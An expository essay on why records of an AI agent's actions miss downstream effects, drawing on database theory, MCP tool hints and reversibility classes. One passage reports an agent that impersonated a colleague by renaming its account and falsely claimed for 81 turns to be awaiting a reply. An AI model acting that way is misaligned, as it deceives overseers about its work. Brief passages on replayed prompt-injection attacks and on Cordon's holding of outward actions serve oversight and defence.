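# Effects of an AI agent's work that its own records cannot see

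## What a change manifest is and which effects escape it

A change manifest (manifest for short) is a list of what an AI agent changed during a task, written for the person who delegated the task. A typical line is "Moved the client meeting to Thursday." The agent, the software that runs it, or a person who goes through the logs afterwards may write the list. The reader wants to know whether it leaves out anything they would have cared about.

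An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task by calling software tools, not only by producing text. A chatbot that only drafts an email is not an agent, but a system that also sends it is. Office chores are an ordinary use. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (February 2026), the US standards agency NIST mentions agents that manage emails and calendars, shop for goods and work on their own for hours.

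A *tool call* is one request from the agent to a program or service, such as "create event" or "send payment". In the Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, a common interface between agents and outside services, the request contains the tool's name, its arguments (the sample call asks a tool called "search" for "otters") and the identity of the software that sent it. The service then returns a response. Unless somebody looks further, the call and the response are the only evidence of what the call did.

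### The office task

Suppose a manager at a small firm gives an agent a handful of chores. The agent moves a client meeting that has 12 invited addresses, one of them a mailing group with 40 members. It closes a support ticket, orders a projector for €480, deletes a shared folder of 40 files and sets up a weekly report to 12 people. To keep things simple, suppose also that each chore takes one tool call and that all five calls succeed. A manifest that comes straight from the calls reads:

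1. Moved client meeting from Tuesday to Thursday (12 invitees).
2. Closed support ticket.
3. Ordered projector, €480.
4. Deleted shared folder (40 files).
5. Created weekly report (12 recipients).

These five lines are material for a manifest; a finished one would also state which kinds of effect its author could not observe. All five are true, and a manager who skimmed them would probably be satisfied, but each leaves something out.

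The meeting's "12 invitees" stands for up to 51 people, eleven individuals plus the forty in the group. According to Google's *Organize events with a group*, an organiser who lacks permission to view the group's conversations and member addresses can still invite the group, but the members then have to add the event to their calendars by hand, and the organiser cannot see their responses. Google's *Invite groups to calendar events* gives a second reason the organiser may not see responses, a total of more than 200 guests. So line 1 could easily miss a group member who never received the change and arrives on Tuesday.

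Line 2 does not show the effect on the customer. Her problem is still there, but she sees that the firm has closed the ticket and concludes that it has given up on fixing it. Line 3 leaves out the seller's order for a replacement projector from its own wholesaler. Line 4 does not show that a client's link to one of the 40 files is now dead, so the client works from an old version.

Line 5 records only the schedule for a weekly email to 12 people, which adds up to 624 emails over a year. One recipient, an outside consultant, finishes her contract in the spring but keeps receiving the firm's figures.

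### Direct effects, downstream effects and the observation boundary

A *direct effect* is a change that a tool call makes in the system it addresses, such as the meeting's new time in the firm's calendar. A *downstream effect* follows from a direct effect through another system or another person's action, such as the seller's replacement order. The manifest's five lines record direct effects, and the five effects it omits are all downstream. Most of the omitted effects fall on a *third party*, such as the client with the dead link. A third party is anyone affected who is neither the user nor the agent's operator (the organisation that runs the agent).

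The *observation boundary* separates the systems whose state the manifest's author can read from everything else. The firm's own calendar lies inside it and a client's inbox lies outside. An effect can fall on either side whether it is direct or downstream. If the helpdesk sends the customer an automatic notice when the ticket closes, that notice is a downstream effect, but somebody at the firm with a helpdesk login can probably read it in the ticket's history. The projector order is a direct effect, but it is stored in the seller's database, and the firm can see only what the order page shows. The boundary also depends on who the author is, since a helpdesk administrator may be able to read more than the agent's account can. A manifest built from tool calls alone therefore misses some effects inside the boundary, which its author can add after checking the systems they can read.

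Even a direct effect can be missing from the list. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) distinguishes events in the outside world from what the agent's software observed of them. An effect either occurred or did not, and "unknown" describes only the software's information about it. In the paper's simplest example, a payment goes through but the acknowledgement never arrives, so the software pays again and the supplier is paid twice.

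An agent can repeat a change even when no reply is lost. Some agents write short programs that make several calls in a row, and if the third call fails, the first two have already taken effect. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) reports that in 70.6% of such cases the agent rewrites the program and makes the completed changes again. A manifest that covered only the final, successful run could then list one projector order when the seller has two. Anyone who opens the order history can see the duplicate, but most downstream effects can't be found that way.

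### Three reasons why effects escape

A version of this problem appeared earlier in research on robots and self-driving cars. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) describes a car that drives through a puddle at speed and splashes pedestrians. The car does well on travel time, but its model omits the fact that people mind being splashed. The paper classes side effects as fully observable, partly observable or unobserved by the agent. It also separates observation from recognition. An agent can register the scratch it made on a wall without knowing that anybody objects to scratches. Something similar can happen with the deleted folder if the storage service returns a list of outside links and the agent attaches no importance to it. Better judgement would fix that omission. Other effects would escape however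 good the agent's judgement was, for three different reasons.

Some effects lie in systems that other people control. Trofimov and Novikov describe booking a flight as one step for the caller but, for the provider, a workflow of unknown depth over operations the caller does not see. Similarly, the response to the projector order might contain an order number and a price, but the seller's stock count, the card company's entries and the wholesaler's paperwork stay in those firms' own systems. The tool's description is little help, because the standard MCP labels let a service mark a tool as destructive or as reaching the outside world, but not specify who can see its effects.

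Other effects are changes in what people believe or do. The customer's conclusion that the firm has given up on her is not recorded in any database, so wider access would not reveal it; somebody would have to ask her. These reactions also outlast corrections. Trofimov and Novikov describe a supplier who acts on an offer that the sender later withdraws. The withdrawal cancels the offer but does not undo the supplier's action. They add that the party who reacts may be another agent's workflow rather than a person.

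Some effects escape the manifest because they have not happened yet. When the manager reads it on the first afternoon, the report has not been sent to anyone and the consultant is still under contract. Even with full access, the author of line 5 could not have listed the emails the consultant will receive after she leaves. A second check in the summer would find them, so it helps to date a manifest and read it as a statement about that date.

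The three reasons overlap. The seller's replacement order, for example, is in someone else's system and may not be placed until next week. It is still useful to ask which reason applies to a given gap, because the remedies differ. One gap calls for a receipt or a login, another for a phone call, and another for a reminder to check again in a month. No single record-keeper can make a complete list, but each of these remedies can help fill in missing effects.

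### Who bears the cost of an omission

The user is the first to deal with effects that the manifest leaves out. The manager has to apologise to the group member who came on the wrong day, send the client the missing file and pay for the second projector, but can do none of this before finding out that it is necessary. Costs can remain even when the agent abandons a task. In another of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, the total exceeds the budget, and the agent's software abandons the trip and cancels the hotel. The flight is non-refundable, so a manifest that recorded only "trip abandoned" would omit the €900 spent on it.

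*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agents that carry stored information from one task to the next, calls such consequences external commitments. These are effects an agent has had on the outside world, such as a payment, a message, a deleted file or a record in an outside system. They often cannot be literally undone, because the agent does not own them. They can only be offset by *compensation*, a further action, such as a refund or a correction, that does not erase the original effect. If the manager restores the 40 files from a backup, the folder comes back, but the client has still done an afternoon's work from the old version.

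Ding and colleagues want every external commitment to keep a link to the stored records that justified it. Suppose the agent ordered the projector because of a note that the old one had failed, and the note turns out to concern a different room. The link lets the manager trace the bad note to a limited set of actions that need repair. That set includes the projector order, which is on the manifest, but the link can't lead to the seller's replacement order because it isn't on any list the manager has.

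The research literature suggests that the manager can expect little help from the software with repairs. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works and found that 269 deal with retrieving stored information, while only 27 offer any form of rollback. None of the 435 reports how well recovery worked, or what resources it took, after an agent's stored state was corrupted.

The total of 27 combines three different operations: reverting a fact in the agent's own memory, compensating for a multi-step task that stopped halfway, and undoing an effect in the outside world. Only the last would undo the projector order once the seller has it, and Ding and colleagues warn that it is rarer than the total suggests. They also call 27 an estimate. In a check on 236 of the works, two coders agreed on the rollback label for only 11 of the 19 works to which either had given it. Ding and colleagues searched specifically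 for work on rollback, so the scarcity is probably not a result of where they looked. However, the figure counts publications, and a particular product may do better or worse.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) covers several recovery tools from 2026, including Planarian, which takes snapshots of local state and records compensating actions for changes made elsewhere. All of these tools still depend on how the outside service treats an effect once the agent has released it. If the projector shop takes no returns, for example, they cannot reverse the purchase.

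People who never agreed to the task are in a worse position than the manager. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) mentions a colleague whose work changes when an agent edits a shared code repository, and a passenger whose travel is cancelled by someone else's agent. The operator can have a complete technical trace of the action even though the affected person was not notified, has no identifier for the action and has no way to get it corrected.

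To see how far public documents deal with this, Shi and DiFranzo coded 63 of them: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. Thirty clearly showed effects on third parties, but only two clearly described a way to recover from a wrong action. Only one clearly described how a person could contest an action and obtain a review, and it was about designing contestable AI in general, not about a running agent. A single primary coder did the work, and the study covers only what the documents make public, so the systems themselves may do more than the documents show.

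The manifest does little to close this gap because it goes to the manager, who does not know that the client had a link to the deleted folder. The client, whose link is now dead, does not know that an agent deleted the folder. If line 4 had mentioned links held outside the firm, the manager could at least have called the client.

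## Why no record kept by one party can list every effect

A manifest is *accurate* if everything it lists happened, and *complete* if it lists everything that happened. All five lines of the office manifest are accurate, but it is incomplete because it omits the wholesaler's order and the client's dead link. A manifest padded with guesses could be complete but inaccurate, listing every real effect along with several that never occurred.

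A record can be both inaccurate and incomplete. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A manifest based on those reports would contain the false entry "Asked Alex Turner" and would probably omit the account's name change, which nobody reversed.

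Accuracy is easier to check than completeness, because the reader can look up what each line reports. Completeness can be checked only within limits, since one rescheduled meeting changes what up to 51 people do on Thursday, and what they do changes other things. Three limits are enough: a boundary *B* (which systems), a set of effect types *K*, and a closing time *t*. *E(B, K, t)* is the set of all the task's effects of types *K* that occurred inside *B* by time *t*. A manifest is complete relative to *B*, *K* and *t* if it lists every member of that set.

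The first line of the office manifest is "Moved client meeting from Tuesday to Thursday (12 invitees)". Let *B* be the firm's calendar, *K* changes to the event's date, and *t* five o'clock on the first afternoon. One such change occurred and the line lists it, so the line is complete. If *K* also includes guests' responses and *t* moves to Thursday morning, the line is incomplete as soon as one guest has declined. If *B* also includes the guests' own calendars, the firm can no longer tell whether the line is complete. Nobody can test the claim "This manifest is complete" unless it comes with such limits.

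### What a missing line means

Suppose the manager sees no line about the contracts folder and concludes that the agent left it alone. This inference relies on the *closed-world assumption*. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) defines this as treating a fact as false if the database offers no proof of it. In Reiter's example, someone who finds no entry in an airline's timetable for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse concludes that the flight doesn't go there. Under the opposite, *open-world* assumption, a missing entry leaves the question undecided.

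Reiter shows the difference with a school of four teachers and three students. The database records that *a* teaches A and B, *b* teaches B, and *c* teaches C. Under the open-world assumption, the database can't answer who does not teach B, because it contains no statement that anyone does *not* teach B. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer is *c* and *d*. To get that answer without the assumption, the school would have to record eight negative facts alongside its four positive ones, and in a larger database the negative facts would far outnumber the positive ones. But the closed-world assumption is only safe if the database has no gaps. If the school didn't know whether *a* teaches C, the missing record would be wrongly treated as proof that *a* does not.

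An airline's list of flights can be nearly complete because the airline creates the flights. The firm's record of its own calendar can be nearly complete too, provided the manifest's author has checked all the changes there. But the firm doesn't control the seller's warehouse, so the absence of a wholesale order from the manifest may only mean that nobody asked. Imielinski (1999), reviewing Reiter's paper, called the two assumptions equally reasonable ways to interpret a database. For a manifest, the choice should depend on the observation boundary. A missing line can mean "no" for systems that the author has fully checked, but it means "unknown" for anything past that boundary.

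Even inside the boundary, an either-or statement can break the closed-world assumption. Reiter gives a database whose only content is that *a* or *b* has some property. Neither case can be proved from it individually, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the database. He proves that this cannot happen in a consistent database of Horn clauses, a form of facts and rules that excludes such either-or statements. An agent's log could easily contain one. For example, after the agent tried two shops, the log might establish that one of them took the projector order but not which. If someone writing the manifest omits both orders because neither is confirmed, the manager is led to think that no order exists. The manifest needs a line saying that one of the two shops took the order, but it is uncertain which.

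### One manifest, two possible histories

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal reason why writing records more carefully cannot make them complete. The paper describes a system, also called Cordon, that holds back an agent's outward actions until it has checked the task as a whole. Any checking mechanism *M* observes only part of an agent's history *H*, which the paper writes as a projection, π<sub>M</sub>(*H*). If two histories have the same projection, *M* can't tell them apart. The paper uses this to explain why a check on single tool calls may pass a task whose harm lies in the combination of steps.

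The same argument applies to manifests. In history *H* the seller orders a replacement projector from its wholesaler, and in *H′* it doesn't. The firm receives the same order confirmation in both, so an author who works only from the firm's evidence writes the same manifest in both. Listing the replacement order would make the manifest inaccurate in *H′*, while omitting it would make the manifest incomplete in *H*, relative to any boundary that includes the seller. The author can truthfully write that the seller *may* have reordered, but that warning doesn't establish that it did. The author can tell which history occurred only by getting new evidence, such as by calling the seller.

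Computer scientists met specific forms of this difficulty long before AI agents existed. Of the four results below, only the two generals problem is a theorem. The other three are distinctions and counterexamples that designers of databases and distributed systems had to work around.

### Real actions

A database *transaction* is a group of actions that either all take effect (the transaction *commits*) or none do (it *aborts*). In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) found that this all-or-nothing rule could not cover every action, and sorted actions into three kinds. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a scratch file, need no undoing. Protected actions, such as ordinary database updates, can be undone, and the system must undo them if the transaction aborts. *Real actions*, such as operating a cash dispenser or an aeroplane's wing, cannot be undone. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's,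 Gray added the example of drilling a hole in a piece of metal.

The system undoes a protected action by restoring the old value from its log. Gray compares the log to the string Theseus followed back out of the Labyrinth, which let him undo his entry but not his killing of the Minotaur. The system cannot undo a real action, so it records the action in the log and waits to carry it out until the transaction commits.

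Gray also describes a travel agent who books flights, a car and hotel rooms for one customer. To the customer this is a single transaction, but each booking is a finished transaction for the company that accepted it. If the customer cancels, the travel agent has to compensate for each booking with another transaction. Until then, outsiders can see the bookings and act on them.

A manifest of an agent's actions should keep each entry even after the agent reverses the action. Suppose the agent orders a projector and cancels an hour later. A list of final states would omit both the order and anything the seller did during that hour. The agent can still postpone real actions, such as placing the order, until the rest of the task is settled, and the manifest can list each one with its reversal. In 1981, Gray wanted a similar log that users could read to find out what had been done and what still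 needed undoing.

### The output commit problem

Long-running programs often save their state at intervals, so that after a crash they can restart from the last saved point, or *checkpoint*. If a program sends a message, crashes and restarts from a checkpoint saved before it sent the message, the receiver still has the message but the sender's restored state has no record of it. A receiver within the same system can also go back to an earlier state. But a printer can't undo a printed character, and a cash machine can't recover money it has paid out, as Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*.

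They therefore treat everything outside the system as one "outside world process" that cannot roll back or help with recovery. Before the system sends this process a message, it must ensure that it can recover the state from which the message was sent, whatever fails later. This requirement is called the *output commit problem*, and meeting it usually causes delay. Systems also commonly store each incoming message safely before the program uses it, because the outside world may be unable to send it again.

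The order of acting and recording also matters for a manifest. If the agent sends a changed invitation before writing the entry, a crash in between leaves the firm with no record of a change the guests have received. If it writes the entry first, a crash can leave an entry for an invitation that never went out. The second error is the better one to risk, because someone can check a doubtful entry but wouldn't know to look for a missing one. So the firm can't rely on a manifest written after the fact, but writing entries first can give it a full list of attempts, some with unknown outcomes.

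In outline, Cordon queues outward actions and records whether each is pending, released, aborted or manually recovered. After a crash, it doesn't resend a dispatched action unless it has evidence that the first dispatch failed to complete. If the crash interrupted a task and only part of the work was logged, a person has to review it. Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows that each contained a risky action, and they report that Cordon intercepted all 45 before the action took effect. This is good evidence that Cordon can control what leaves the system, at least in workflows they designed, but the tests don't measure what recipients do with an action once it has left.

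### Hidden channels

By the early 1990s, several systems could deliver messages between computers in *causal order*, meaning that if one message might have influenced another, every recipient got the earlier one first. The systems inferred possible influence from which messages each computer had sent and received. In *Understanding the Limitations of Causally and Totally Ordered Communication* (1993), Cheriton and Skeen objected that influence also travels through *hidden channels*, such as a shared database or the physical surroundings, which the messaging system doesn't record.

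Their first example is a factory. One computer receives a request to start processing a batch, then a second receives a request to stop. Each updates a shared database and then announces the result to the other computers. The database records the two changes in the right order, but the announcements can arrive in reverse order, so that a third computer receives "stop" before "start". No message passes between the first two computers, so the messaging system has no information connecting their announcements.

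In the other example, the hidden channel is a fire. A program that controls a furnace detects a fire and sends a warning. A separate monitor detects that the fire has gone out and sends a "fire out" message. The fire starts again and the first program sends a second warning, but a third program receives the "fire out" message last, so it wrongly treats the fire as out.

Suppose an agent closes a customer's support ticket and also sets up a weekly report that counts open tickets. The count falls by one, and a manager who reads the report cancels a temporary worker's shift. The agent's log contains both calls but no message between them, because the closed ticket affected the report through the helpdesk's database. So even a full record of messages doesn't prove that two events are unconnected.

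Once someone has identified an outside channel, the record can account for it. Cheriton and Skeen suggest putting version numbers on the factory's batch records so that a recipient can put the announcements in order. The report could likewise include which state of the helpdesk data it used. Cheriton and Skeen concede in a footnote that outside channels can cause trouble even then, for instance in very long-lived transactions, where people may have to sort out the inconsistencies. An office task whose effects unfold over weeks seems closer to those transactions than to their factory example. Finding every channel is harder still, and they write that it is very difficult to guarantee that none exist.

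Birman replied sharply in *A Response to Cheriton and Skeen's Criticism*, calling their paper's account of ordered messaging distorted and incomplete, and unfair to Isis, one of the systems it criticised. That dispute was about whether ordered messaging is worth having. Someone writing a manifest needs only the narrower point that a message log can miss a real influence, and the factory and fire examples are enough to establish it.

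### The two generals problem

Two generals on separate mountains will win if they attack together and die if they attack at different times. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. In *The Two Generals Problem*, Benevides traces the puzzle to a 1975 paper by Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber.

Dahlin's lecture notes for a university course give a typical exchange. The first general proposes eleven o'clock and the second agrees. The second can't know that the agreement arrived, so the first writes back to confirm. The second must then acknowledge the confirmation, but that acknowledgement could be lost too. No number of further messages helps, and Dahlin stresses that this is true even if every message gets through.

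*Two Generals and Time Machines* gives a formal proof, which can be sketched informally. Suppose a plan guarantees that the generals always act alike, and that they attack at eleven if the first *n* messages arrive and all later ones are lost. Now suppose message *n* is lost too. Its sender sees what he saw before, so he still attacks, and the plan guarantees that the other general does the same. The same argument applies to message *n* − 1, and so on down to the first, so the generals attack at eleven even if no message arrives. But without the message that proposed eleven, the second general cannot know the hour, so no such plan exists.

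The firm and the projector seller face the same problem as the generals. If a confirmation arrives, the firm knows that the seller has the order, but the seller doesn't know that the confirmation arrived. If none arrives, the firm can't tell whether the order or the confirmation was lost. No exchange of messages over an unreliable link can guarantee that both firms' records agree at a given moment, such as the manifest's closing time.

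A blog post also called *The Two Generals Problem* describes a more modest aim, in which both generals must attack but not at the same time. One attacks when he receives the message, and the other when he receives the acknowledgement. The post compares this to software that books a flight through an outside service and then emails the customer. Purchasing software can use the same approach if it repeats an unanswered order under the same reference number and the seller discards duplicates. Until the seller answers, the manifest can only list the order as unanswered.

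### Would logging everything solve the problem?

A firm could log and keep every call, every response and every byte that crosses its network, and much of this is worth doing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that agent frameworks often fail to record which outside effects they have already released, and a thorough log would fix that. But the log would have to cover every route by which the agent can act, because it would miss any call that bypassed it. For this reason, Cordon refuses tools that can't describe their effects, or else records their use as a boundary violation.

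Even if the firm manages all this and knows everything it sent and everything that came back, its log is the same whether or not the seller reordered, and whether the client used an old copy of the file or waited for a new one. Other people took those actions with what the firm sent.

The seller, the wholesaler and the client could pool their logs with the firm's. This would help a great deal, but the result would no longer be a record kept by one party, and all three have commercial or privacy reasons to refuse. The pooled logs would also lack what the customer privately concluded and anything that happens after the logs close.

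### Three grades of claim

An author can still make strong claims about part of the work, as long as the manifest separates them from weaker ones. The grades below differ in what a reader may infer from a missing line.

| Grade of claim | What a reader may infer from a missing line | Entry for the projector |
|---|---|---|
| Complete for calls issued | The agent made no such call | Sent one order request |
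| Complete for changes that providers acknowledged | No acknowledgement of such a change had arrived by the closing time | Seller confirmed one projector, €480 |
| Open-ended for everything further | Nothing | Seller may have reordered stock; not checked |

The claim about calls holds only if the agent cannot bypass the log and the software writes each entry before sending the call. The claim about acknowledged changes does not cover every change, because a provider can make a change and its reply can then get lost. An author should therefore compare the two lists and give each call without an acknowledgement its own line, since it either failed or took effect without the firm's knowledge. If the seller's confirmation never came, the manager would see that line and know to ring the seller before ordering another projector.

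## Sorting an agent's actions by how far their effects can travel

Some of the evidence for a manifest exists only before the agent acts. Until it deletes the shared folder, someone with access can open the sharing settings and find the client's name there. After the deletion, that list may be gone too. Whoever writes the manifest should therefore class each tool call before it runs, by answering four questions:

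1. What does the call change? Note the old value as well as the new one.
2. Who can see the change? Include people outside the firm and the members of mailing groups.
3. What reacts to it? Look for a *trigger* (a rule in some system that starts an action when a given change occurs), a *webhook* (an automatic message that one service sends to another's web address when an event occurs) and people who would act on the news.
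4. Who could restore the earlier state? It may be the agent, an administrator, another firm or nobody.

When an agent closes a support ticket, both the helpdesk staff and the customer can see the new status. The helpdesk may also email the customer, and a webhook may cause the billing system to issue an invoice. Anyone with a helpdesk login can reopen the ticket, but that won't recall the email or the invoice. The action's class should depend on whichever effect is hardest to undo, and any unanswered question about its effects should count as the worst case.

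The class can be assigned to the tool or to each call. The blog post *The Compensating Transaction Your Agent Never Runs* (tianpan.co, 2026) assigns it to the tool, so every agent using the tool inherits the same handling. This is simple, but one "update event" tool can move both a private reminder and a meeting with 51 people. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) starts from the tool's broadest effect and lowers the class only if the call's arguments match a narrowly defined safe form. Arguments don't qualify just because they contain no alarming word. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT looks like a harmless read, but it can call functions that change data.

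### What the tool hints are worth

A tool may come with some information about how far its effects can travel. In MCP, the interface between agents and outside services, a *server* is the program that offers a service's tools. The server's author can attach four hints to each tool.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | False |
| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite, not only add | True |
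| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no additional effect | False |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside systems or people | True |

The defaults are cautious, so a tool without hints is treated as if it may destroy things, reach outsiders and have a further effect each time it runs. According to the Model Context Protocol project (2026), many servers ship without hints, and the software that connects agents to them varies in how strictly it applies the defaults.

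A server's author can label a tool read-only and have it delete files anyway. When the project first discussed hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how anyone could use a flag they couldn't trust. The project compromised by calling every label a hint and letting each client (the software on the agent's side) decide how much weight to give it. The documentation in Model Context Protocol's *MCP TypeScript SDK* adds that clients should never base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers. A firm that runs its own calendar server has better reason to trust that server's hints.

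Even accurate hints cover only part of the four questions. An email tool can be accurately labeled "not destructive" because it only adds a message, but the recipient can't unread it. The hints also describe the tool in advance, so they are the same for the private reminder and the client meeting. A Model Context Protocol working group is considering whether hints should be able to change from call to call.

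### Five classes of reversibility

In a study dated November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi replace the yes-or-no hints with five classes. Each class describes a call that succeeds as requested, so the classes do not cover malfunctions. They drafted a registry of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, and the last column below gives the number of tools in each class.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Tools |
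|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, as no outside state changes | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The agent can write back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify the user | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a budget the user approved earlier | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort; also covers changes to access and availability | Ask each time | 39 |
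| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the effect | Never act without authorisation | 115 |

R1 requires more than an undo button. The earlier state must be on record in full, the agent must already have the authority to restore it, and no outside party must have seen, received or acted on the change. An audit log that only proves what the old value was meets just the first condition.

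To compare the hints with the registry, Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into classes by a fixed rule. A read-only tool becomes R0, and any other open-world tool becomes R4. Of the remaining tools, destructive ones become R3 and the rest become R1. No combination of hints gives R2, because no hint covers compensation.

Comparable hints were found for 481 tools, and the hints and the registry gave different classes for 118 of them. The hints gave the higher class for 85 and the lower for 33. Ten of those 33 were R4 in the registry but R0 according to the hints. If the software asks for approval from R2 upwards, using the hints instead of the registry would change the outcome for 61 tools, removing the approval request for 20 and adding one for 41.

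These figures measure disagreement rather than error, because nobody has established that the registry is right. Waghmare and Sufi drafted it with AI help and also conducted the evaluation. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. His ratings matched the draft for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six. For 139 of the 148, he approved an AI's proposals in batches, so Waghmare and Sufi rightly decline to call the result independent agreement.

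The overall match of 51% also depends on the sample, which included every R1 and R2 tool. Reweighting to the registry's mix of classes raises the match to about 74%, because agreement was high on R0 and R4. But Sufi moved 30 of the 31 tools drafted as R1 to a higher class. This disagreement is serious because the agent may make changes with R1 tools first and tell the user afterwards.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested some recovery claims. In one test, an agent edited a file, a second writer then changed it, and the experimenters restored the agent's saved copy. The file returned to its starting state, but the second writer's work was lost every time. A method that merged the versions kept that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line. In another test, reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain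 text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. The class of "close tab" therefore depends on the browser and on how the page saves its text.

In a third test they replayed 2,158 recorded runs of one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which contained malicious instructions. They could link 29 successful attacks to a particular action. A rule requiring approval before every write would have triggered a request at 18 of those actions, while their own rule would have triggered one at all 29. All 11 extra cases came from treating web reading as a possible leak, since a request for a page can carry data out. In harmless runs, their rule would have triggered only slightly more approval requests, 1,904 compared with 1,895. But no users received these requests, so the replay cannot show whether they would have refused the attacks.

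The authors also note that their 738 successful checks of the classing software show that it follows its own rules, not that the rules are correct, and that the recovery tests used artificial files on local machines. The study does not show that the classes can account for hidden downstream automations, which is where a manifest's author would most like help.

### Does an automatic notification count?

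Suppose an agent corrects a typo in a shared document and the service emails everyone who follows it. The agent can restore the old text, but that doesn't remove the email from anyone's inbox. Waghmare and Sufi place a call in R4 if its purpose is to deliver content to outsiders, even if the sender can later delete the message. If the notice is only a side effect, they classify the call by whether the underlying change can be undone. They acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance, and that a reviewer who counts every possible notice may choose a higher class.

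One practical reason to leave incidental notices out is that almost any tool for shared work can notify somebody. If every possible notice led to R4, the agent would need the same permission to fix a typo as to publish the firm's accounts, and a manager who keeps getting such requests will probably stop reading them. Another reason is that notices depend on settings that the person labeling a tool cannot know.

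The argument for counting automatic notices is that recipients act on them, whatever the agent intended. A client who gets an automatic notice that a meeting has moved to Thursday rearranges her week just as she would after a personal email. Leaving the notice out is also hard to reconcile with R1's condition that no outside party has seen or received the change.

The narrower reading seems workable for deciding when to interrupt the user. A manifest should still list the notice emailed to the client, because listing it takes one extra line and leaving it out hides an effect on a third party. The manifest's author can class the event's new time as R1 and the email as R4, since restoring the original time does not recall the email.

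### Compensation and sagas

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, define the difference between reversing an action and compensating for it. An action *a* is reversible if some inverse action *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as it was:

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

Here "exec" means carrying out the action, ∘ means "after", and "id" means no change. A compensable action has no such inverse, but some further action leads to an acceptable state. Their example is cancelling a booked ticket for a fee. Their proof that no planner can avoid the cost of compensation follows from these definitions. Only changing the tools or the order of work can reduce that cost, for example by adding a cancellation option or leaving the irreversible steps until last.

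A *saga* extends compensation to a whole task. Zhai and colleagues trace the idea to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem. The designer pairs each step with an offsetting step, and if the task fails partway, the software runs the offsetting steps for everything already done, usually in reverse order. Suppose an agent books a room, orders a projector and emails the guests, then finds that no caterer is free. It sends the guests a correction, cancels the projector and releases the room.

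However, each offsetting step is a new tool call that can fail, cost money or produce effects of its own. The steps may also run through different companies with different rules, according to another blog post (tianpan.co, 2026). If a guest has already bought a train ticket, the correction does not undo the purchase.

Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi put intended delivery to outsiders in R4. The classifications differ because Zhai and colleagues ask whether the result is acceptable under the user's revised instructions. That test suits an agent whose user has changed their mind, but the recipient never agreed to treat the correction as sufficient. R4 is therefore the safer class for a manifest that covers third parties.

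Resetting the agent does not replace compensation. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an AI annotator judged that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of 95 failed runs. A restored agent can also repeat a payment it already made.

### Classing the office task

The table applies Waghmare and Sufi's definitions to the five calls. The middle columns show how much depends on the dispute about notifications.

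| Call | Class without automatic notices | Class with them | Changed argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move client meeting | R1 | R4 | Event has no guests: R1 either way |
| Close support ticket | R1 | R4 | Call includes a message to the customer: R4 either way |
| Order projector | R2, if the shop cancels for a known fee | R2 | Item on final sale: R4 |
| Delete shared folder | R3 | R3, or R4 if the service emails its members | Permanent deletion with no backup: R4 |
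| Create weekly report | R4 | R4 | Manager is the only recipient: R1 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Telling the guests is arguably the purpose of moving a meeting, and if the call includes an instruction to email them, the notice is no longer incidental. The meeting would then be R4 on either reading. The projector's R2 covers only what the firm would pay to cancel, and the seller's replacement order from its wholesaler may stand even if the firm cancels.

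Deleting the shared folder is R3 even if the agent can restore it from a recycle bin, because R3 includes changes to other people's access. Deleting a private folder with a working recycle bin would be R1. When the weekly report call succeeds as requested, it sends the firm's figures to an outside consultant. The schedule takes a second to delete, but doing so after the first email only prevents further ones.

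### Holding outward effects until a check

Classing a call before it runs is most useful if the software can then hold it back. Cordon, the system that checks a task as a whole before releasing its outward actions, treats local and outward changes differently. It applies file edits and deletions to a private working copy, which the agent can read and build on. Messages, orders and other outward actions go into an *outbox*. Each entry records the destination, the content, the information the content came from and whether anyone has approved it. Chen and colleagues write the condition for releasing a task *T* as:

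commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*<sub>t</sub>) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

The task may take effect only if it satisfies the constraints *C*<sub>t</sub>, which are the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the firm's policy. Its outward effects *E* must also all still be in the outbox, and Cordon must still be able to reverse the local writes *W* and deletions *D*.

In an example from Chen et al., an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Reading logs and messaging colleagues are both routine, but Cordon records that the message derives from the secret.

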